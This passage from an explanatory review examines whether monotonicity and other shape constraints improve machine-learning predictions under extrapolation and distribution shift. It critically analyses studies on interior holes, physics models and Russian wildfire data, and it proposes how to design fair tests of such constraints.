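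Polynomials may benefit more because they tend to rise or fall very steeply beyond the data, which gives a constraint more to correct. They are also easier to constrain, because the training method solves for the best polynomial that satisfies a form of the constraints instead of searching by trial and error.

The three extra functions show that the effect can be large in either direction. One is a valley that levels off towards the edges. With 10% noise on this function, the constraints cut the polynomial's error outside the training range from about 388,000% of the variance to 63%, and basic genetic programming's error from 79% to 20%.

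On a function with a single peak, the constraints raised the error of basic genetic programming from 39% to 265%. Predicting the average test value every time would give an error of 100%. All four constrained versions of genetic programming had exactly the same median error, 265.25%, so they probably often returned the same formula. It was likely a constant, since a flat line never rises or falls the wrong way. A constant close to the average of the training data, which includes the peak, would be much too high for test points near the edges.

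Haider and colleagues say in their abstract that shape constraints help to improve extrapolation. They are more cautious in their conclusion, where they report no convincing evidence that constraints help more outside the training range in general and call the effect "very problem specific".

### Holes in the middle of the data

It is usually easier to predict inside a gap in the training data than beyond the edge of the data. With one feature, monotonicity gives both a lower and an upper limit inside a gap, but only a lower limit beyond the largest training value, as in the earlier example with f(3) and f(8).

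With several features, an additive model can also fill a hole by combining what it has learned elsewhere. Suppose a city's records contain small houses far from the centre at €150,000, large ones far from the centre at €300,000 and small central ones at €250,000, but no large central houses. A model that simply adds an effect of size to an effect of location must predict

300 + 250 − 150 = 400,

or €400,000, for a large central house. Monotonicity only requires at least €300,000. The additive prediction is more specific, but it is €100,000 too low if such houses really sell for €500,000 because size matters more near the centre.

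The additive model needs examples of large houses and of central houses to do this. If the largest house in the records has 200 m², no combination of other examples shows what an extra 50 m² is worth.

Dimitriadis and colleagues tested this kind of structure on interior holes. Their model's smooth curves are splines, which are made of short pieces joined at knots. To create the holes, they used an evolutionary algorithm that repeatedly changed which region of a dataset to remove, looking for regions that a simpler model trained on the rest could not predict. The simpler model was a nearest-neighbour model for 28 datasets and a support vector machine for 12. They then trained the spline model and LightGBM on the remaining data and tested both on the hardest of these regions.

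Performance was measured by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always predicting the average outcome, and negative for worse ones. Each model's drop in R² is the difference between its score on an ordinary random test and its score in the removed region. On the 22 datasets in the final comparison, the drop was on average 0.247 smaller for the spline model than for LightGBM (95% interval 0.048 to 0.488).

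Two datasets account for most of this average. The spline model's advantage was 2.117 on laptop prices and 1.249 on a dataset called "treasury", but averaged only 0.10 on the other 20. The direction of the result is more consistent, since the spline model lost less on 18 of the 22 datasets. The median advantage was 0.12.

### Which datasets counted

Dimitriadis and colleagues started with 40 datasets and excluded 18 after seeing the results. They removed a dataset if

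- both models had an R² below 0 in the removed region, because neither had learned anything useful about it
- both had an R² above 0.9 there, because the region was too easy
- neither had an R² above 0.5 in the ordinary test, because neither could predict the outcome even without a shift.

Each rule is reasonable by itself, but together they favoured the spline model. In the paper's supplementary table, LightGBM lost less on 12 of the 18 excluded datasets. Across all 40 datasets, the spline model lost less on 24. If the models were equally good, a split at least that favourable to the spline model would occur by chance about 13% of the time.

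The first rule also excluded the spline model's worst failures. On two datasets about computer activity, its R² in the removed region was −111 and −232, while LightGBM's was about −5.5 on both. The spline model's mean squared errors were 17 and 36 times LightGBM's. Including these two datasets would change the spline model's average R² advantage of 0.247 to a disadvantage of about 13.6. A few very large errors can dominate an average of R², so the number of datasets on which each model did better is more informative here.

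The laptop data contributed most to the spline model's advantage, but they were a borderline case for exclusion. In the supplementary table, the spline model has an R² of −0.012 on these data and LightGBM has −2.356, so the first rule should have excluded them. But the figures in the main table imply that the spline model's R² was slightly above 0. Without the laptop data, the average advantage is 0.16.

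The way the researchers chose the holes may also have affected the results. A nearest-neighbour model averages the outcomes of nearby examples, so, like the trees in LightGBM, it can't continue a trend into a hole. Searching for holes where nearest neighbours predicts badly may therefore find ones where LightGBM does too. The spline model's average advantage was 0.31 on the 16 datasets whose holes were chosen with nearest neighbours and 0.07 on the six where support vector machines were used, although six datasets are too few to confirm this explanation.

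### Smoothness or additivity?

The lattice ensemble might have beaten the random forest on other countries in 2016 because of the model's form rather than monotonicity. The result from Dimitriadis and colleagues makes this explanation more credible, but it doesn't separate the effects of smoothness and additivity, because the two models they compared differ in both. LightGBM predicts in steps and can combine many features at once, while the spline model is smoother and combines at most two.

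Training also did little to keep the spline model smooth. The researchers defined a roughness penalty but set its weight to zero, so only the form of the curves kept them smooth, and the finest curves had 64 knots. Some fitted curves and surfaces had steep slopes and sharp bends where there was no data. Such behaviour might explain the failures on the computer data, and a true monotone constraint could prevent some of it. But the researchers did not fit monotone versions of either model, so the experiment doesn't show whether the constraint would have helped.

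Tan compares monotone trees with a strictly increasing network and shows that, even with the same constraint, the form of the model determines how it behaves beyond the training data.

### Evidence from the physical sciences

Physical laws often fix the direction of an effect, and researchers often need predictions for conditions they haven't measured. *Conformal Quantile Regression for Neural Probabilistic Constitutive Modeling* gives this as a reason to model materials with monotone networks instead of splines. Outside the data, a spline's behaviour depends largely on its knot positions and end conditions. This is consistent with the spline model's success on interior holes, where the curves usually have data on both sides.

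*Physics-Constrained Learning of Dose-Dependent Spectral Degradation in Metal–Organic Frameworks* (2026) studies how an electron beam damages a porous crystal, using measurements at only nine doses. A cubic polynomial and an unconstrained neural network both fitted the nine points almost perfectly, with an R² of 1.000 for every signal, but their predictions became physically impossible beyond those doses. The predictions of a network penalised for breaking physical rules, including the rule that signals must not rise with dose, stayed within bounds and never increased.

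However, the penalised network fitted the training data poorly. For two signals, its R² on the nine training points was only 0.006 and 0.027, hardly better than a flat line. The study attributes this to another penalty, which made the network follow an assumed equation for the damage. The comparison therefore can't isolate the effect of monotonicity. Checking whether the extended curves are physically possible is also a weaker test than comparing them with new measurements at higher doses.

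In *Neural Network Enhanced Polyconvexification of Isotropic Energy Densities in Computational Mechanics* (2025), a network learned to calculate energy functions that satisfy a generalised form of convexity. Its predictions remained fairly accurate for material parameters slightly outside the training range but became noticeably worse farther out.

Choosing the right family of curves can help even without a direction constraint. Kim, Chae and Smith (2025), in *Robust extrapolation in nuclear mass predictions using physics-related activation functions*, predicted the masses of atomic nuclei from their numbers of protons and neutrons. They trained a neural network on the inner part of the chart of measured nuclei and tested it on the outermost ones, so they could check the extrapolations against measurements. Replacing the network's usual activations with functions related to the physics significantly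 improved the predictions.

Built-in knowledge can also be correct but insufficient. *Extrapolation across Phase Transitions with Polynomial and Kernel Regression* (2026) tests whether models trained on one side of a phase transition can predict how a material behaves on the other. For a magnet, the energy curve should change from one valley to two. A network penalised for violating known physics correctly learned that the curve is symmetric but did not predict the two valleys. Three other networks with different built-in structure also failed to recover the true curve.

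## How can one tell whether a constraint helped?

The difference in performance between a constrained model and its unconstrained counterpart is hard to interpret by itself. If the constrained model does only slightly worse, the rule may be right, or the constrained features may hardly matter to its performance. If it does better, the gain may be real or due to luck. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to know how much the model's performance depends on the constrained features and how much the results vary by chance.

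### A limit on the price

Boris Kriuk proved in *The Cost of a Physics Prior Is Bounded by the Ablation Gap* that a shape constraint cannot cost more than the features it covers are worth. As before, let F be the set of functions that the unconstrained counterpart can represent, C the subset that obeys the rule, and R(f) the error of function f on the test distribution. Let A be the functions in F that ignore the constrained features. If a function ignores floor area, its prediction stays the same as floor area rises, so it never falls. Every function in A therefore obeys the rule and belongs to C, and

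min R(f) over F ≤ min R(f) over C ≤ min R(f) over A.

Subtracting the first term from all three gives

0 ≤ price ≤ ablation gap,

where the ablation gap is the performance that the model loses without the constrained features. Suppose the best house model has a mean squared error of 600, and the best one without floor area has 1,000. Any monotone rule about floor area, right or wrong, can then raise the lowest possible error by at most 400. If the number of reviews is worth only 5, even a completely wrong rule about reviews costs at most 5.

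The proof works for any rule that a flat curve satisfies, including concavity, convexity, a single peak and a limit on steepness. It also works for penalties that are zero when the model doesn't use the feature. It doesn't work for a rule that requires a minimum effect, such as "each extra square metre adds at least €1,000", because a flat curve breaks that rule.

Constraining how a model uses a feature can worsen its fit as much as removing the feature would. Suppose every small house sells within a month and no large one does, but the rule doesn't let the predicted chance of a sale fall as size increases. The best the model can do is ignore size. If the rule worsens the fit almost as much as removing the feature would, that is therefore a sign that the rule is wrong. If it worsens the fit far less, that is weak evidence that the rule is right. If removing the feature would barely change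 the fit, this comparison gives no evidence about the rule.

All of this applies to the best function in each set, which training may not find, especially under shift. In the earlier example, where the relation reverses, both models learned a slope of +1 and had a squared error of 9 at x = 2, where the true value was −1. A model that ignored x would have predicted 0, with an error of 1. The price was zero and the ablation gap was −8, which would violate the bound if the learned functions were the best in their sets.

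*A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance* (Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues, 2020) defines the importance of a group of features in the same way as the ablation gap, and shows how to estimate it with a margin of error. One trains a flexible model on all the features and another without the group, then compares their scores. Small errors in the two models have little effect on the estimate, because performance near the best function falls only with the square of the distance from it. The method needs a separate test when the true importance is zero.

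### The wildfire study

Kriuk applied the bound to 26,681 fires in Russia. The records, collected in *Advancing Eurasia Fire Understanding Through Machine Learning Techniques* (Kriuk, 2025), cover 13 months and give each fire's type, coordinates and weather. In the 2026 study, the models predicted three classes that Kriuk ranked by severity: controlled burns (333 records), uncontrolled burns (2,711) and wildfires (23,637).

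Under the textbook rules, predicted severity never falls as temperature or wind speed rises, and never rises as humidity or rainfall rises. For the main results, Kriuk instead took each rule's direction from the training data, using the feature's average effect in an unconstrained model. All the models were boosted trees with the same settings. Some also had latitude and longitude as unconstrained features.

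The score was macro-F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for the three classes, so the 333 controlled burns count for a third of it. For each class, F1 is 2PQ / (P + Q), where P is the share of the model's predictions of that class that are right and Q is the share of the class's members that the model finds. A model that always predicts "wildfire" is right 88.6% of the time and finds every wildfire, so its F1 for wildfires is 0.94. Its F1 is zero for the other two classes, so its macro-F1 is only 0.313.

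Kriuk tested every model on random splits and on splits that held out whole blocks of the map. Each model trained on about four fifths of the records either way, so training-set size does not explain the differences.

| Test data | Price, with coordinates | Gap, with coordinates | Price, without coordinates | Gap, without coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | 0.047 | 0.129 | 0.347 | 0.423 |
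| 1-degree blocks | 0.046 | 0.094 | 0.169 | 0.255 |
| 2-degree blocks | 0.018 | 0.043 | 0.132 | 0.190 |
| 5-degree blocks | 0.023 | 0.018 | 0.111 | 0.184 |
| 10-degree blocks | −0.014 | 0.005 | 0.084 | 0.128 |

With the textbook directions, the prices with coordinates were similar: 0.050 on random splits, 0.014 with 2-degree blocks and −0.020 with 10-degree blocks.

The constraints did less harm as the shift grew, with or without coordinates. This doesn't by itself show that constraints help most under shift, because the weather features also became less useful, which left less benefit for a constraint to remove. With coordinates, the constraints removed 37% of that benefit on random splits and 42% with 2-degree blocks, so their relative harm was no smaller on the shifted data.

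The models without coordinates show the problem more clearly. When the test changed from random splits to 10-degree blocks, the unconstrained model's score fell from 0.736 to 0.441, while the constrained model's fell only from 0.389 to 0.357. The constrained model was stable mainly because it had learned so little. A model that always predicts "wildfire" scores 0.313 on every one of these tests, and its gap to the unconstrained model would also shrink, from 0.423 to 0.128. A shrinking gap is therefore poor evidence that a constraint protects against shift. A model that ignores the constrained features is a useful control, because the constrained model should beat it if the constraint is worth having.

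### Coordinates as a stand-in for weather

On random splits, the same kind of constraint reduced performance seven times as much without coordinates as with them. Weather varies by region, but so do farming, forests and the habits of people who light fires. A model with coordinates can therefore learn which regions have many burns without using the weather. Coordinates alone gave about three quarters of the full model's advantage over always predicting "wildfire" on random splits, and 85% with 2-degree blocks.

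The same thing could happen with a model of house prices that includes each house's postcode. Suppose its builder wrongly requires that price never fall with distance from the centre. The rule would barely raise the error, because the postcode already gives the distance to within a kilometre or so. The builder might conclude that the rule was harmless, or even correct.

Milà, Ludwig and colleagues (2024), in *Random forests with spatial proxies for environmental modelling*, studied features of this kind, which have no causal effect on the outcome but stand in for unobserved factors that do. In simulations, random forests that used them did badly in new areas, but tests on random splits generally favoured these forests. Such features can be very informative within a known area. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Location Encoding Methods for Species Distribution Modelling* (2026), for example,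 found simple transformations of coordinates surprisingly effective for predicting where species live.

A model may learn details of its training area that are useless elsewhere. *Spatial Transferability of Machine Learning Downscaling Under Varying Surface and Orographic Conditions* (2026) describes a network trained on a single area crossed by the Seine to add fine detail to coarse weather maps. Without land-surface data, the network memorised grid positions and added an imprint of the river to maps of other places.

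Coordinates did not fail like this in the wildfire study. With 2-degree blocks, a model using only coordinates scored 0.560, compared with 0.503 for one using only weather. One reason may be that the shift was mild. At 60° north, a 2-degree block is about 220 km north to south and 110 km east to west, so no fire in it is more than about 55 km from the edge. Most neighbouring blocks are in the training data, and the decision trees can extend what they learned there. Training on western Russia and testing on the Far East would be harder.

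A builder who will use the model in the same region, with coordinates, can rely on the smaller loss in accuracy from the constraint. But the smaller loss isn't evidence that the rule is true, and the loss may be larger in a new region. It is best to report the ablation gap beside the loss and to repeat both measurements without any feature that could act as a proxy for the constrained ones.

Published results sometimes allow a rough check. The bound applies to constraints in either direction, so the performance loss from a reversed constraint gives a lower limit for the gap. In Koklev's credit benchmark, reversed constraints reduced AUC on Give Me Some Credit by 21% and correct ones reduced it by 0.2%, so stand-in features can't explain the small loss from the correct constraints.

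### Why was the price so high without coordinates?

Without coordinates, the constraints removed 82% of the gain from the weather features on random splits. The constrained model correctly identified no controlled burns. By the reasoning above, the rules may have been wrong.

The classes are types of fire, and nobody measured how severe each fire was. In the 2025 analysis, Kriuk found that strong wind was the clearest sign of both kinds of burn. These are the two lowest classes, but under the textbook rule, stronger wind can never lower the predicted class. Natural fires, which belong to the top class, were associated with humid surroundings, which also contradicts the rule. Kriuk suggested that burns depend on weather that brings people outdoors. If so, the weather partly predicts who lit the fire rather than how badly it burned.

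The ranking of the classes is also uncertain. In the 2025 paper, a random forest failed to identify any uncontrolled burns, partly because there were so few. In the 2026 study, uncontrolled burns are eight times as common as controlled ones, and the unconstrained model identifies them well. The two papers may have grouped the records differently. If the later one swapped the two kinds of burn, part of the severity order is backwards.

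The training data could not establish the directions of the weather effects either. Kriuk estimated each of the four effects in 15 training sets, and only 13 of the 60 margins of error excluded zero. The estimated effect of rainfall was opposite to the textbook direction in six of the 15 sets.

Another possible reason the constraint hurt performance so much is that exact weather readings can identify particular fires. The 26,681 records contain only 2,581 different temperatures and 532 different wind speeds, so fires that burned close together on the same day probably share their readings. An unconstrained tree can learn that fires with one particular combination of readings were burns. A monotone tree usually cannot, because a low prediction for one combination requires predictions at least as low for all cooler, calmer, more humid and wetter ones. On random splits, some test fires would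 share readings with training fires, which would help the unconstrained model. This would also explain why the unconstrained model's advantage shrank so much when whole blocks were missing from the training data.

Violation counts fit this explanation. Kriuk moved each weather feature slightly up and down and recorded whether the predicted severity rose or fell. With coordinates included, the unconstrained model's predictions moved against the textbook direction in 48% of these checks, about the rate expected by chance. Kriuk attributes this to the model relying little on weather when it has coordinates. But the unconstrained model without coordinates relied entirely on weather, and its predictions also moved the wrong way in 48% of the checks on random splits.

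The number of violations is therefore a poor guide to whether a constraint will help. The two unconstrained models had nearly the same violation rate, but imposing the textbook rules worsened performance by 0.050 in the model with coordinates and by 0.352 in the model without them.

### The noise floor

Kriuk also used the bound to estimate the smallest effect of a constraint that the experiment could measure. If one model can represent every function that another can, its best function is at least as good. Kriuk compared 318 such pairs and found that the more restricted model scored higher in 18 of them, by at most 0.022. Kriuk treats any effect smaller than this as too small to interpret. By that standard, the effects of 0.018 and −0.014 in the table are too small to interpret.

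The floor also allows a check before any constrained training, which needs only two unconstrained models, one with the weather features and one without. With coordinates, the ablation gap between them was 0.018 for 5-degree blocks and 0.005 for 10-degree blocks. The performance lost to the constraint has to lie between zero and the gap, so an experiment that cannot resolve differences below 0.022 cannot measure that loss for either gap.

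But the floor mixes the best functions with trained models, and the two need not rank in the same order, because a restriction can stop training from fitting noise. The largest reversal may be an example. Kriuk added sunlight as a feature, with a rule that more sunlight never raises predicted severity, and the score with 2-degree blocks fell from 0.585 to 0.563. In the data, severity rose with sunlight, so the best function that obeyed the rule would probably have ignored sunlight. The trained model apparently used it anyway and did worse on new blocks. The advantage of the simpler model, which left sunlight out, could well come from regularisation.

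Kriuk acknowledges that every reversal could have this explanation, and therefore calls the floor a resolution rather than a count of errors. But the rule still cannot detect a benefit. The floor is the size of the largest reversal, and a constrained model that beats its unconstrained counterpart counts as a reversal, so no gain from a constraint can exceed the floor. If the constraints had raised the score by 0.10, the floor would have been at least 0.10.

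A theorem shows that when a constraint appears to improve accuracy, the improvement can be real. Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Galichon (2008), in *Improving Point and Interval Estimates of Monotone Functions by Rearrangement*, studied making an estimated curve monotone by sorting its values into increasing order. Suppose the true prices at three floor areas are 200, 300 and 400 thousand euros, and a model predicts 260, 240 and 420. Sorting gives 240, 260 and 420 and cuts the mean squared error from 2,533 to 1,200. Isotonic projection, which averages the first two values, would cut it to 1,800.

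They proved that if the true relation is monotone, sorting the predictions never increases the error, whatever method produced them. The mean squared error often falls, and it must fall if the estimate decreases somewhere that the truth increases. With several features, one sorts along each feature in turn. The theorem has the same limits as Yang and Barber's for mean squared error: it doesn't cover shifted mixes of inputs or constraints imposed during training. It doesn't cover macro-F1 either. But it shows that an experiment in which a constraint reduces the error isn't necessarily flawed.

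One has to repeat the experiment to tell a regularisation gain from luck, because only luck averages out over many repetitions. Kriuk ran everything with one random seed. Running the same configuration again gave identical results, which shows only that the software is deterministic. With 10-degree blocks, the map had just 40, about eight per test fold, so dividing them differently could have changed the scores considerably.

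Kriuk resampled the blocks to get margins of error. With the textbook directions and 10-degree blocks, the constrained model was ahead by 0.020, with a 95% interval from −0.013 to 0.053. The interval includes zero, so it doesn't establish a gain, whatever the floor. The resampling also reused the same trained models, so the interval leaves out variation between training runs.

That variation can be large. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) measured a different kind of noise floor by training a language model repeatedly with the same recipe and new seeds. The usual error bar reflects only the choice of test questions, and the scores varied about twice as much as it would suggest. This kind of floor would suit shape constraints better because it comes from retraining one model, so it doesn't count a constraint's benefit as noise.

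### A fair test

Researchers can find out whether a constraint helps more under shift by training a constrained model and an otherwise identical unconstrained one on the same examples and features, then testing both on matched and shifted data. Using the same trained models for both tests keeps the training size equal, which the Play Store comparison did not do.

The following numbers are invented. Researchers have house sales from twelve towns, in six pairs. In each pair, they train on 2,000 sales from one town and test on other sales from that town (matched) and on sales from its partner (shifted). They retrain 20 times per pair, with new seeds and new random training samples. The gain is the average reduction in mean squared error due to the constraint.

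| Pair | Matched gain | Shifted gain | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 70 | 58 |
| 2 | 5 | 30 | 25 |
| 3 | 15 | −10 | −25 |
| 4 | 8 | 48 | 40 |
| 5 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| 6 | 10 | 22 | 12 |
| Average | 10 | 30 | 20 |

The average gain is three times as large on the shifted data as on the unshifted data. The difference between the two gains has a standard deviation of 28.5 across the pairs, so the standard error of its average is 28.5/√6 = 11.6. With six pairs, a 95% margin is 2.57 standard errors, or about 30, so the extra gain under shift is 20 ± 30 and could be zero. The gain on the shifted data is 30 ± 29, so the constraint probably helped in new towns, but these results don't establish that it helped more there than on the unshifted data. With twelve pairs and the same average and spread, the extra gain would be 20 ± 18.

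As in the Play Store experiment, retraining more times is no substitute for testing on more shifts. If the difference within a pair has a standard deviation of 15 between training runs, twenty runs give a margin of about 7. Researchers who had only the first pair would then report an extra gain of 58 ± 7, those who had only the third would report −25 ± 7, and both results would look conclusive.

Both kinds of repetition are still necessary, because seeds can matter more under shift. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026), which tests methods for judging how far to trust a language model's answers, found that results varied more between seeds as the shift grew. For one method, the standard deviation under a large shift was 0.10 on a single dataset and 0.05 when averaged over three. Tan used five seeds, but all the shifted test data came from one simulated process.

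The unconstrained model also needs proper tuning. Kriuk gave every model the same fixed settings, which may have let the unconstrained trees overfit. In the house example, suppose the constrained model's error in a new town is 900, and the unconstrained model's is 960 with default settings but 925 after tuning. More than half of the apparent gain of 60 then came from leaving the unconstrained model untuned. Both models should get the same number of tuning attempts and the same validation data. Settings that suit matched data may not suit shifted data, so researchers who have sales from another town could repeat the tuning on those.

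Researchers should write down the constraints before they see any results, so that picking the best rule afterwards cannot inflate the gain, as it may have in the Play Store experiment. They can take the constraints' directions from the training data, as Kriuk did, but the experiment then tests a procedure for finding rules rather than knowledge missing from the data.

Two more models would help explain a gain. One leaves out the constrained features, which gives the ablation gap. The other replaces the constraint with an ordinary penalty on steep or wiggly curves, tuned like the baseline. If the penalised model does as well as the constrained one on the shifted data, the gain came from simpler curves, not from the direction of the constraint.

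Finally, researchers have to decide beforehand whether to measure gains in absolute or percentage terms. Suppose a constraint cuts the error from 600 to 570 on matched data and from 1,200 to 1,140 on shifted data. The gain doubles from 30 to 60, but it is 5% both times. Someone who cares about total losses in euros could say the constraint helped more under shift, while someone who compares models by percentage improvement could disagree.
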